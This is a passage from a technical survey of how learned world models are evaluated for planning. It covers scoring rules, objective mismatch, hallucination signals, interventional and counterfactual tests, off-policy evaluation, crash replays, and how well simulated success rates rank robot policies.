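Suppose three equally likely rollouts put the dot 8, 10 and 12 cm past the door, and the recording shows 11 cm. The rollouts miss by 1.67 cm on average, and two independent draws from them differ by 1.78 cm on average. The CRPS is the first number minus half the second, or 0.78 cm, and lower is better. Predicting 10 cm with certainty would score 1 cm, and rollouts at 2, 10 and 18 cm would score 2.11 cm, so both false confidence and excessive vagueness make the score worse. For a model such as LeWorldModel, which gives no probabilities, the CRPS is the absolute error.

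These scores are averages over recorded attempts, so they don't measure how much the optimizer's curse inflates the predictions for the plans a planner selects.

### Why accurate models can plan badly

In 2020, Nathan Lambert and colleagues described a problem they called objective mismatch. Developers train a world model to predict the next step accurately, but they want it to produce good decisions. Yu and colleagues recount that one-step accuracy is often uncorrelated with success at control. The average error weights every moment equally, whereas a grasping task may depend entirely on the few frames in which the fingers meet the cube. A model with limited capacity can lower its average error by predicting the background accurately.

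Christopher Grimm and colleagues worked out in the same year which errors are harmless. Their idea, value equivalence, uses the Bellman update, the standard calculation that turns predictions into values:

$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows when policy π acts in state $s$, and $v$ assigns a value to each state. Two models are equivalent for a given list of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and value function on the list.

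For example, suppose an action always leads to state A. States A and B are worth 10 and state C is worth nothing. A model that always predicts B is wrong about the next state, yet it values the action correctly. Another model predicts A 95% of the time and C 5% of the time. It is nearly always right about the next state, but it values the action at 9.5 (ignoring the discount and any immediate reward). If another action is worth 9.8, this more accurate model leads the planner to choose that worse action.

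The first model's error is harmless only for this task. If someone later changes the task so that B is worth nothing, the model becomes dangerous even though its accuracy hasn't changed. This is a good reason to name tasks and policies in the contract. As the list of policies and value functions grows, fewer inaccurate models qualify as equivalent. A planner that searches thousands of plans needs a long list, so it can tolerate fewer errors than a comparison of five fixed policies can.

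### Video quality and success at tasks

In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mismatch in video models. The video model generated what an agent would see under each candidate plan, and the agent replanned as it went. The tasks, all in simulators, were recognising partly hidden objects, finding the place where a photograph was taken, answering questions about a building, and handling objects with a robot arm.

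On the recognition task, success was only loosely related to the video's visual quality, as scored by models trained on human preferences. It was more clearly related to controllability, measured as the similarity between the predicted view and the view the action actually produced. This is evidence against judging a model by how good its video looks. If anything, it favours checking predictions against recordings in which the actions vary, because controllability is itself measured against true outcomes.

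Further training on examples labelled with actions helped most models. With Wan2.1, an open video generator, recognition rose from 58.3% to 62.6% and navigation from 38.2% to 45.1%. The same agent without a world model scored 50.3% and 35.4%. However, the highest recognition score, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that took its instructions as text and had no such training.

On the robot-arm task, adding a world model barely helped when the agent already had a capable policy. The success rate rose from 44.5% without a world model to 46.5% with the best one. That is about four more successes in 200 episodes, which could easily be chance. With a weaker starting policy, the success rate rose from 24.0% to 44.7%.

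As on the door task, the choice of judge affected the results. Zhang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model that picked the navigation plans with a simple formula that compares the predicted view to the goal photograph. With Wan2.1 unchanged, success rose from 45.1% to 48.6%.

*WorldArena* (2026) tests 14 world models on the quality of their video and their usefulness for producing training data, evaluating policies and planning actions. According to Yu and colleagues, the rankings by video quality and by usefulness differ. The benchmark's main score, EWMScore, covers only the video. *IMPACT* (2026), a paper on training world models, explains that the score is the average of 16 measures, each scaled to between 0 and 1, multiplied by 100. Each measure can contribute at most 6.25 points, so a model that loses 0.4 on a measure of controllability can make up the loss by gaining 0.2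 on each of two measures of visual quality. Yu and colleagues prefer to report the levels separately for this reason.

### Whether the model keeps track of the situation

A model can predict well without representing its situation coherently. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues devised a two-part test of this coherence. A model should treat two histories as the same from then on if they lead to the same true state, and distinguish them if they lead to states with different possible futures. In a building with a locked door, the model should distinguish histories by whether the robot picked up the key, but not by which corridor it came down. Vafa and colleagues showed that a model can do well on standard probes and still fail this test. Yu and colleagues don't include the test in their ladder, but use it to explain failures at the higher levels.

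A planner also needs its imagined states to retain the information. Kwon, Delavari and Nam tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*. They trained a probe to detect obstacles from the model's internal state and measured it by AUC, the chance that it scores a random case with an obstacle above a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe reached 0.85 on states that the model had updated with camera observations. On imagined states, its AUC fell steadily, to 0.71 after 15 steps. The car avoided no obstacles unless the researchers supplied the obstacle coordinates directly.

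Kwon and colleagues used the same probe throughout, so they conclude that the transition model loses the information. That is plausible, but the imagined states might instead encode obstacles in a way that a probe trained on observed states would miss. Training a second probe on imagined states would help distinguish these explanations. The study used only one training run, but it still gives a useful warning about uncertainty. The planner used disagreement among several predictors as a sign of uncertainty, and that disagreement was no better than guessing at indicating obstacles (AUC 0.52).

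### Predicting where a world model will hallucinate

Hansen and Wang made the most thorough attempt so far to find where such failures occur. They call a prediction a "hallucination" if it looks fluent but differs from what would really happen. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, with the action and reward at every step. The recorded behaviour includes expert controllers, random actions and people playing with a keyboard. The simulators remain available, so anyone can check a prediction against the true outcome. Hansen and Wang trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later.

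They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- Perceptual: the model misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. An unfamiliar maze may come back with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from the training data.
- Action-marginalised: the predicted future is plausible but hardly depends on the action. To detect this, they swap actions between examples and see whether the error rises by at least 10%.
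- Scene-diverging: a long rollout arrives at something impossible, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point. In the measurements, a rollout counts as divergent if it is no better than repeating the last frame.

Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals that require no labels or extra training. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. This model produces each prediction by refining random noise in several passes, and the second signal is how much the prediction still changes in the later passes. The third is how much predictions disagree when they start from different random noise. Busy scenes inflate all three signals, so they divide each one by the amount of motion in the scene.

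Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.89 for detecting ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for detecting divergent scenes. An error that the model makes consistently could still go undetected, because repeated predictions will agree.

On the ten unfamiliar tasks outside its training data, the model's rollouts were 12.5 dB worse than repeating the last frame on PSNR, a measure of image similarity. Hansen and Wang then had the planner seek out situations where the first signal was high, and collected 50 trajectories per task. After further training on these, the rollouts were 3.0 dB better than the repeated frame, and the planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325. Training on expert or human data gave a score of 0.362, and random actions scored 0.118. The "real" trajectories came from simulators, not physical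 robots. The training also included ten familiar tasks, for a total of about 1,000 trajectories.

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of coverage, meaning that the model has seen too little of some situations and actions. The experiments with new data support this, and so does a simpler one, in which sampling every task equally during training improved rollouts by 0.88 dB. But the number of training frames for a task barely predicted hallucination, with AUCs of 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for divergent scenes. Frame count is a crude measure of coverage, since a thousand near-identical frames cover very little. Distance from the nearest training examples is more direct and predicted better, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.73, though it was still worse than the three signals.

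The amount of motion in a scene, used alone, reached 0.93 for divergent scenes, almost as high as the signals themselves. The definition of divergence may partly explain this, because when little moves, repeating the last frame is nearly perfect and even a good model will struggle to beat it. Hansen and Wang also tested only one model size and one basic design, so they can't rule out that a different design would hallucinate less on the same data. Their results show that collecting the right data reduces hallucination in simulated tasks, but not that poor coverage is the main cause of it.

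One of their comparisons shows objective mismatch again. After training on 50 trajectories per task in which the agent did nothing, rollouts on the new tasks improved from 12.5 dB worse than the repeated frame to 0.7 dB better, but the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.163. The cause may be the policy that suggests the search's starting actions, rather than the world model, because that policy imitates recorded behaviour and an agent that does nothing would be a poor one to imitate. The scores also rest on only three episodes per task. Still, a tester who looked only at prediction error would have chosen the version with the lower planning score.

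## Testing predictions about actions that were not taken

A recording can only be used to check predictions about the actions in it. A planner that compares 300 plans needs predictions for all 300, and at most one of those plans matches what somebody did. Accuracy on recorded outcomes may therefore be weak evidence that the predictions for the other 299 are accurate.

### Three questions about one action

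Someone who wants to know what happens when a car brakes early may mean any of these:

- What usually follows early braking? Counting trips in a log answers this. The notation is P(crash | early).
- What would follow if someone made the car brake early, whatever the driver would have chosen? This is an interventional prediction, P(crash | do(early)). The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an action set from outside.
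- Yesterday the car braked late and crashed. Would it have crashed if it had braked early, with the same ice and the same traffic? This is a counterfactual in the strict sense.

A planner choosing its next action needs interventional predictions, which estimate what would happen if it took a given action. Counterfactual predictions, which an accident investigator needs, change the action in a past case but hold that case's chance events fixed. Many researchers write "counterfactual" for both, so it helps to check which one an author means.

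### How a log can reverse the right answer

Suppose half of all trips are on icy roads, but the log doesn't record ice. Drivers can see the ice, and they brake early on 80% of icy trips and 20% of dry ones.

| Road and braking | Share of all trips | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Icy, early | 40% | 10% |
| Icy, late | 10% | 20% |
| Dry, early | 10% | 1% |
| Dry, late | 40% | 2% |

Early braking halves the risk on either surface. But the log shows

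$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{early}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.01}{0.5} = 8.2\%$$

and the same calculation for late braking gives 5.6%. Early braking looks worse because drivers do it mostly on ice. If someone set the action on every trip, half the trips would still be icy, so early braking would give 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% and late braking 11%.

A planner that learns from this log will brake late. It will predict crashes on 5.6% of trips but crash on 11%. A larger log would make its estimates more precise without correcting them. Testing on held-out trips wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same drivers produced those trips and the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated on them.

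### When a log is enough

If the log did record ice, the analyst could compute the crash rate separately for each road condition $x$ and weight the results by how common each condition is:

$$P(\text{crash} \mid do(a)) = \sum_x P(x)\, P(\text{crash} \mid a, x)$$

Yu and colleagues give two conditions under which logs support interventional predictions. The first is that no hidden factor, such as ice in this example, influences both the choice of action and the outcome. The second is that the log covers the actions in question well enough. If every driver braked early on ice, no log of their trips could provide the 20% figure for late braking. A deployed planner's log has similar gaps because it records results only for the actions the planner chose, as a later section discusses.

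A hidden common cause isn't a worry when the log contains everything the controller used to choose its actions. Yu and colleagues think this condition is met in fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot set-ups. It is met by a script that steers a dot using only the recorded image, but probably not by a human driver who feels the tyres slip.

Videos of people don't come with a record of the actions, so a world model trained on them needs another model to infer the actions from the frames. Suppose a hand closes on a wet mug and the mug slips out. A model that infers the action from the result might label this as not gripping. If it labels every failed grip this way, the training data will contain no failed grips, and the world model will learn that gripping always works. Yu and colleagues point out that resetting the scene doesn't solve this, because the action-inference model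 is itself learned and makes errors. Any test then measures that model and the world model together.

### Returning to the same state and trying something else

A branch test avoids these difficulties by executing the actions. The tester saves a state, runs one action sequence, restores the state and runs another. The world model predicts both outcomes from the same starting point. Yu and colleagues define the interventional prediction error as

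$$\text{IPE} = \mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim Q}\left[d\big(\Phi(\hat\tau), \Phi(\tau)\big)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the set of histories $h$ and action sequences $a$ that the tester tries, $\hat\tau$ is the predicted trajectory, and $\tau$ is what happens when the machine executes $a$ after $h$. The function Φ picks out what matters for the task, such as the dot's position, and $d$ measures distance.

They add a measure of the action's effect, which compares two actions from the same start:

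$$\Delta = d\big(\Phi(\tau^a), \Phi(\tau^{a'})\big), \qquad \hat\Delta = d\big(\Phi(\hat\tau^a), \Phi(\hat\tau^{a'})\big)$$

$\Delta$ is the real difference and $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted difference. Suppose action $a$ leaves the dot in the doorway, at 0 cm, and action $a'$ moves it 4 cm into the next room.

| | After $a$ | After $a'$ | Mean error | Action effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0 cm | 4 cm | – | 4 cm |
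| Model A | 2 cm | 6 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm |
| Model B | 2 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm | 0 cm |
| Model C | 4 cm | 0 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm |

Models A and B have the same prediction error, but Model B ignores the action, so it is useless for choosing between the two actions. Model C predicts the correct size of the effect but the wrong direction. The distance between predicted outcomes measures only the size of the effect, so testers should also count how often the model ranks the actions correctly.

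When outcomes are partly random, each branch needs several runs, or the tester may mistake luck for an effect of the action. Resetting is easy in a simulator but laborious on a real robot, where someone has to put the objects back. For real robots, Yu and colleagues suggest at least a small set of branches on a handful of tabletop tasks, scored on the positions of the gripper and the objects. Matching similar moments from different recordings is easier, but the evidence is weaker because nobody controlled which actions were taken. A later section describes tests of language models on orders that were never given in the board game Diplomacy.

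### What branches revealed about a small planner

The choice of branches matters as much as their number. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) studied a small model that both proposes actions and predicts their results, on the task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. Pandya used 164 of 206 human demonstrations for training and kept the rest for validation and testing. To make the branches, Pandya reset a simulator to every fourth recorded state, added random noise to the next eight actions, and executed them, which produced 6,013 branches. Pandya trained one version of the model on demonstrations alone and the other on an equal mix of demonstrations and branches, with the same number of updates, and repeated the training 15 times.

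Given the recorded actions from held-out demonstrations, the two versions were almost equally accurate over 15 steps, with normalised errors of 0.011 and 0.012. Given random actions, the version without branches had an error of 14.8 pixels in the block's position after ten steps, compared with 7.1 pixels for the version with branches. On a normalised measure, the version without branches did slightly worse than a forecast that ignored the actions and used the outcome of doing nothing.

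Both versions also scored the same 256 candidate plans in each of 1,911 states. Training on branches raised the rank correlation between the scores and the true costs from 0.49 to 0.80. Regret, the loss from not choosing the best candidate, fell from 7.56 to 2.77, where one unit is roughly a pixel.

The difference in control was large. Without branches, the best search reached a mean overlap with the target of 43.8%, compared with 72.1% when the same model followed its own policy without searching. With branches, search reached 78.4%. A tester who had looked only at recorded actions would have rated the two versions equal and missed that planning made the version without branches perform worse.

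Pandya also separated the effects of bad proposals and bad scores. Keeping the learned proposals but scoring them with the simulator raised the overlap by 12.2 percentage points. Keeping the learned scores but using simulated states to make the proposals gave no detectable gain, so improving the scoring helped this planner more. But when each search started from the previous plan instead of the policy's latest suggestion, the overlap was only 49.4%, even with exact simulation.

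The branches didn't make the model's predictions reliable. For the selected plans, it predicted 10.9 pixels of progress on average, but the actual average was 1.2. Some of the improvement in ranking may come from moving the pusher towards the block, which lowers the cost without moving the block. A policy that only imitated the demonstrations reached an overlap of 78.3%, about the same as the search.

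These results come from a simulator that gave the model the block's exact position. A separate study of door opening, with a different architecture, showed a similar pattern. Adding noisy recordings reduced regret in all ten training runs and raised the planner's success rate from 78.6% to 88.2%, but direct imitation succeeded 98.6% of the time.

### Reweighting the log

When nobody can execute new actions, off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from the logs of an old one. The standard method, importance weighting, counts an episode more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it:

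$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $G_i$ is the total reward in episode $i$, π is the new policy, and μ is the policy that produced the log. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so the method needs no world model. This makes it attractive for checking a planner, whose own estimate depends entirely on a world model.

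Suppose a robot made 100 trips. It took the left door 80 times and succeeded on 40, and took the right door 20 times and succeeded on 18. A new policy would take the right door 90% of the time. Each left trip gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and each right trip gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The new policy's estimated success rate is (40 × 0.125 + 18 × 4.5)/100 = 86%. However, this estimate depends mostly on the 20 right trips, and by a standard formula the 100 weighted trips provide about as much information as 25 unweighted ones.

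The problem becomes severe over many steps because the weights multiply. If the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new one always takes a particular action at each of ten steps, only one episode in 1,024 will match on average. With 1,000 episodes, there is a 38% chance that none match and the estimate is zero. If a single episode matches and succeeds, the estimated success rate is 102%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $n$ keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, but it still depends on only one or two episodes. If a planner outputs exact motor commands, its actions may not match any in the log.

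Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem with the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*. The logged moves were random, and importance weighting gave relative errors above 0.8 for all three policies they evaluated.

Weighting doesn't remove the bias from hidden common causes either. In the braking log, drivers brake early on half of all trips, so evaluating a policy of always braking early gives those trips a weight of 2. The estimated crash rate is again 8.2%.

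Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, built a medical example in which two evaluation methods both gave the higher rating to the worse of two policies. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis under a good treatment policy, left each patient's glucose level and diabetes status out of the log, and learned a world model from the remaining data. They then computed the best policy according to that model. Importance weighting and simulation in the learned model both rated this new policy above the original, but it performed worse than the original in the true simulator.

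In the true simulator, a patient goes home when all four vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped. The learned model included every sign except glucose. Because glucose problems were fairly rare, it learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops when the other three signs are normal. The new policy would therefore have stopped treating some patients whose glucose was dangerously low.

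### Why experiments can't settle a past case

Even unlimited branch tests cannot settle strict counterfactuals, which concern what a different action would have done in the same trial. Suppose two actions, A and B, each succeed half the time. In one model of the world, a single coin flip determines both outcomes, so either action would succeed on heads and fail on tails. In another model, A would succeed only on heads and B only on tails. No experiment can distinguish the models, because each trial executes only one action and each action succeeds half the time in both models.

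Yesterday the machine tried A and failed. B would certainly have failed too if the same coin flip decides both results, but would certainly have succeeded if B's coin always lands opposite to A's.

A simulator can replay a case with the same random seed and a different action, but the result depends on how the programmer chose to turn random numbers into outcomes. Another simulator with identical probabilities could give the opposite result.

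The ambiguity doesn't affect averages, because over many past cases B would have succeeded half the time in both models. An evaluator can therefore compare policies without choosing between the models, but needs to choose one to explain a particular failure.

To answer such questions, researchers use a structural causal model, which writes each outcome as a fixed function of the action, the situation and some hidden random numbers. They infer which random numbers fit what happened, replace the action, and run the function again. The answer depends on the function they assumed. Oberst and Sontag propose one for outcomes that fall into categories, based on the Gumbel-max trick:

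$$Y = \arg\max_j \{\log p_j + g_j\}$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of outcome $j$, and each $g_j$ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The outcome with the largest sum occurs, so each outcome $j$ has exactly probability $p_j$ of occurring. To find out what another action would have done, one keeps values of $g_j$ that fit the observed outcome and replaces $p_j$ with the other action's probabilities.

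Under this model, outcome $j$ can replace the observed outcome $i$ only if the other action raises the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. One of their examples has four outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Other action | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Outcome 2 occurred. A simple alternative to the Gumbel-max model is to draw one random number between 0 and 1 and assign each outcome part of that range. The other action would then certainly have led to outcome 3 if the parts are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, but to outcome 4 if they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3. The Gumbel-max model gives a 77% chance of outcome 2 again and a 23% chance of outcome 4. It rules out outcome 3 because the other action makes that outcome less likely.

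The Gumbel-max answer is the most natural of these, but Oberst and Sontag say that no data could show it to be correct. It always matches the shared coin in the two-coin example. Testers should treat its answers as leads to investigate. In the sepsis example, the counterfactual estimate of the new policy's value was about as over-optimistic as the others. But the counterfactual analysis also identified the patients, roughly 10% of the total, who died but would probably have lived under the new policy, according to the model. A doctor who checked those patients' charts could find the missing glucose readings.

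### Replaying a recorded situation

Predictions about actions that were not taken are easier to test when most of the uncertainty is about the situation rather than what each action does. Buesing and colleagues used a version of Sokoban in which moves have fixed results, but the player sees each tile only 10% of the time. They gave the model the exact rules, so it only had to learn what starting boards look like. The boards it invented were often unsolvable, and policies performed very differently on them than on real boards. When the model inferred the board from a full recorded episode and replayed other moves on it, its estimates of how policies would perform became accurate.

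This needed favourable conditions. The rules were known, no hidden factor influenced the logged moves, and the model that inferred the boards had seen the true boards in training. As Buesing and colleagues warn, a model that infers the situation wrongly may attribute a bad outcome to the action when the environment caused it, and then overrate the alternatives.

### Reconstructing crashes

Developers of automated cars use replays to study accidents that are too rare to wait for. When a human operator had taken over a test car, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, also used replays to simulate what would have happened in the next few seconds without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes such results as "informative, but not definitive", partly because models of human behaviour were still being refined.

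*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know the purpose of the work, reconstructed the crashes from police reports and other evidence. The Waymo researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with their software. They could do this for 91 drivers in 72 crashes.

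When the software replaced the driver who made the first unexpected move, it avoided all 52 crashes, mostly by ordinary lawful driving such as stopping at red lights. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle struck the car from behind, were unchanged.

The simulation assumes that the other driver doesn't react, even if the real one braked or swerved. Scanlon and colleagues call this generally conservative, since a real driver often helps to avoid the collision. But it could also make the software look safer than it is. A real driver who brakes in panic may stop in the gap that the automated car is steering into, whereas the simulated driver keeps going and leaves it clear.

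The test also requires an assumption about timing. If the original driver was speeding, a car that obeys the limit would reach the junction later and might miss the crash altogether. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the timing of the software-driven car's approach so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. This makes the test harder and more useful, but it means the test measures how the software handles a similar conflict rather than what would have happened that day.

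The researchers ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result. However, they used a single reconstruction of each crash, so the percentages don't reflect uncertainty about speeds and positions. All the crashes also came from human driving, so the set couldn't include new kinds of crashes that only an automated car would cause.

Later work also makes assumptions about the other driver. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle still follows a predetermined path while the automated car's behaviour varies. *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023) instead assumes a theory of mind for each driver, meaning a model of how that driver makes decisions.

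A tester can't check an assumption about how other drivers would have behaved against the original event, but can vary it. *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (2020) swaps in different policies for the surrounding vehicles, one vehicle at a time. If the automated car avoids the crash only when the other driver behaves in one way, the result depends on that assumption.

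Replays can also help a developer decide which failures are worth fixing. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts the simulation one minimum reaction time before a failure and tries a modified planner. Starting much earlier could produce an entirely different drive. But the method may class a crash as unavoidable if the planner's mistake was approaching a junction too fast ten seconds before the crash.

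## Testing whether the simulator ranks policies correctly

Branch tests and crash replays check one action or one accident at a time, but developers often want to know which of several finished policies to put on the robot, without running each one hundreds of times on hardware. A world model can help if it ranks the policies correctly, even if its individual predictions are rough. Yu and colleagues call this ability level L6.

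### Running every policy twice

The tester runs each policy in the world model and again in the trusted environment, then compares the success rates. Both runs are closed-loop, and the world model receives real images only at the start.

The policies should differ clearly in strength. A policy that succeeds half the time can easily score 40% or 60% in 50 trials, so two policies that are five points apart may swap ranks from one set of real trials to the next. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of their policies partly by fine-tuning one robot policy on all, half or a fifth of its data.

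The real and simulated runs should also begin from the same situations, because otherwise a difference in success could come from easier starting positions. In *PiL-World*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) started each real attempt and its matching simulated attempt from the same camera images and instruction.

It also helps to run the trusted environment twice. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their runs in a conventional simulator, the two sets of success rates had an average correlation of 0.94. A world model whose success rates had a 0.94 correlation with the simulator's would therefore match the simulator about as closely as a repeat run does.

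### Measuring the agreement

Let $J_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $\hat J_i$ its simulated success rate. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (J_i - \bar J)(\hat J_i - \bar{\hat J})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (J_i - \bar J)^2 \,\sum_i (\hat J_i - \bar{\hat J})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages over the policies. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope or height. The Spearman correlation does the same calculation on ranks. Pairwise ranking accuracy is simpler: it is the share of pairs of policies that the model puts in the right order.

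None of these measures directly counts the cost of a reversal. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) does. Xuanlin Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of real robot tasks. For each policy, the tester finds the reversed pair with the largest real difference in success, and then averages over all $N$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; |J_i - J_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the model reverses } i \text{ and } j]$$

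Some papers use the difference in rank instead of the difference in success, so two values of MMRV may not be comparable.

Here is an example with five policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| B | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| C | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| D | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| E | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

The correlation is 0.96, and nine of the ten pairs are in the right order; only C and D are swapped. They are really 10 points apart, so MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1)/5 = 0.04. The version based on ranks gives 0.4. If C and D were really 40 points apart, the original MMRV would rise to 0.16, but the rank version would still give 0.4.

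These results are good enough for choosing the best policy, E, or for dropping A before any more real trials, but not for choosing between C and D, where the policy the model ranks higher has a real success rate 10 points lower. They also can't show whether a policy is ready, because the model overstates success by 19 points on average. If a warehouse requires 70% success, C, D and E all pass in simulation, but only E passes in reality. The results are also unreliable for measuring the size of an improvement. Replacing A with E raises success by 60 points in reality but only 40 in the model.

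The tester could fit a line to the five points and use it to correct later scores, so a simulated 80% would become about 66%. This correction is reasonable for another policy of the same kind, but with only five policies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1 by the usual formula.

### Results on robots

*WorldGym* (2025) introduced a set-up that later studies have reused, in which robot policies act inside a video model and a vision-language model labels each attempt a success or failure. One suite has 17 tasks with ten starting images each, for 170 attempts per policy. The real success rates come from an earlier paper, so the comparison uses averages rather than paired attempts. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran this suite with three policies in five world models.

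Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team ran a larger test in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), using a simulator built on the video generator Veo. The team compared eight versions of its policies on five tasks for a two-armed robot, with more than 1,600 real-world trials, and reported that the simulator predicted the policies' relative performance.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, used three policies, four tasks and 200 real attempts, or about 17 for each policy on each task. Simulated and real success had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other world models. But the model overrated weak policies. The line they fitted was

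$$\text{simulated} = 0.82 \times \text{real} + 10.5$$

in percentage points, so a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would score about 19%. Before they added simulated examples of missed grasps to the training data, it would have scored 26%. The correlation barely registered this improvement, rising only from 0.93 to 0.95.

Ma and colleagues tested one policy, saved at several stages of its training, on three two-armed tasks divided into 154 test subtasks. The correlation was 0.94. For one of those stages they also report the success rates:

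| Task | Real | PiL-World | Ctrl-World (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 83.3% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| Stacking bowls | 96.7% | 92.5% | 24.1% |
| Stacking blocks | 50.0% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

The average gap was 12.0 points for PiL-World and 63.2 for the baseline. PiL-World underrated the policy on every task, whereas ProWorld overrated weak policies, so a correction fitted to one world model won't necessarily work for another.

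In *Inertial Video World Models*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four policies on opening and closing drawers, with 18 attempts per policy on each task. Their model carries the contents of the scene forward from frame to frame instead of redrawing them. Its success rates differed from the real ones by 15.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.6 for WorldGym's model and 29.0, 31.7 and 42.1 for three others. The real rates came from separate physical trials published with SIMPLER, so these errors include the effect of any differences in starting conditions between the simulated and physical trials.

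Gao and colleagues also report that their model ranked the policies in the correct order, with simulated success rates of 13.9%, 55.6%, 58.3% and 69.4%. Each rate comes from 36 attempts, so the two middle policies differ by only one success (20 versus 21). The model clearly separates the weakest policy from the rest, but the order of the middle two could easily be due to chance.

### High correlations with every ranking wrong

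The correlations for ProWorld and PiL-World pool the results from all tasks, which can hide bad rankings. Suppose two policies attempt an easy task and a hard one:

| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A, easy task | 90% | 80% |
| Policy B, easy task | 80% | 90% |
| Policy A, hard task | 20% | 10% |
| Policy B, hard task | 10% | 20% |

The correlation over these four points is 0.96, the same as in the five-policy example, yet the model ranks the worse policy higher on both tasks. The correlation is high because the model correctly predicts which task is easier.

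To avoid this, a tester can compute the correlation across policies within each task and then average the results. Zhang and colleagues did so for seven world models, using five policies on each of 20 simulated two-armed tasks and 50 reference runs per policy and task. The best model reached 0.60, and the next best reached 0.26. Another scored −0.31, so it tended to rank worse policies higher. The policies and tasks differ from those in the other studies, so pooling may explain only part of the drop from 0.95. Still, a pooled correlation isn't good evidence that a model can rank policies correctly for a particular task.

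*GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports over 324,000 evaluation rollouts across seven world models and eight tasks. That many rollouts can make each simulated success rate precise, but learning whether the ranking holds for other policies requires testing those policies too.

### Three correct choices out of three

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, tested plans instead of policies. Their system, OneLife, uses a language model to write the rules of a survival game as short programs, based on one playthrough. The researchers compared two plans in each of three situations, running each plan ten times in the real game and in the learned one.

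| Situation | Better plan | Worse plan | Real result | OneLife's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting zombies (damage rate) | Make a sword first | Fight at once | 2.0 v 1.0 | 2.03 v 1.67 |
| Mining stone (stones) | Make a pickaxe first | Mine at once | 3 v 0 | 3 v 0 |
| Making swords (swords) | Reuse one table | Build a table for each | 4 v 2 | 4 v 2 |

The model ranked all three pairs correctly, but coin tosses would do the same one time in eight. Even a model that reversed 63% of such pairs would have a 5% chance of getting all three right. The plans were easy to tell apart, since in two of the situations the better plan at least doubled the yield in both worlds. In the zombie fight, the predicted margin was about a third of the real one, so the model might have ranked a closer pair in the wrong order.

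The same model did worse on a separate test. When Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state with six to ten impossible ones, the model ranked the true state first only 18.7% of the time. A model can evidently choose between very different plans while getting many details wrong. Ranking is therefore a useful test of a modest ability, but success on a few easy comparisons is poor evidence of how well a model will handle the close ones a planner has to make.

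### Who decides what counts as success

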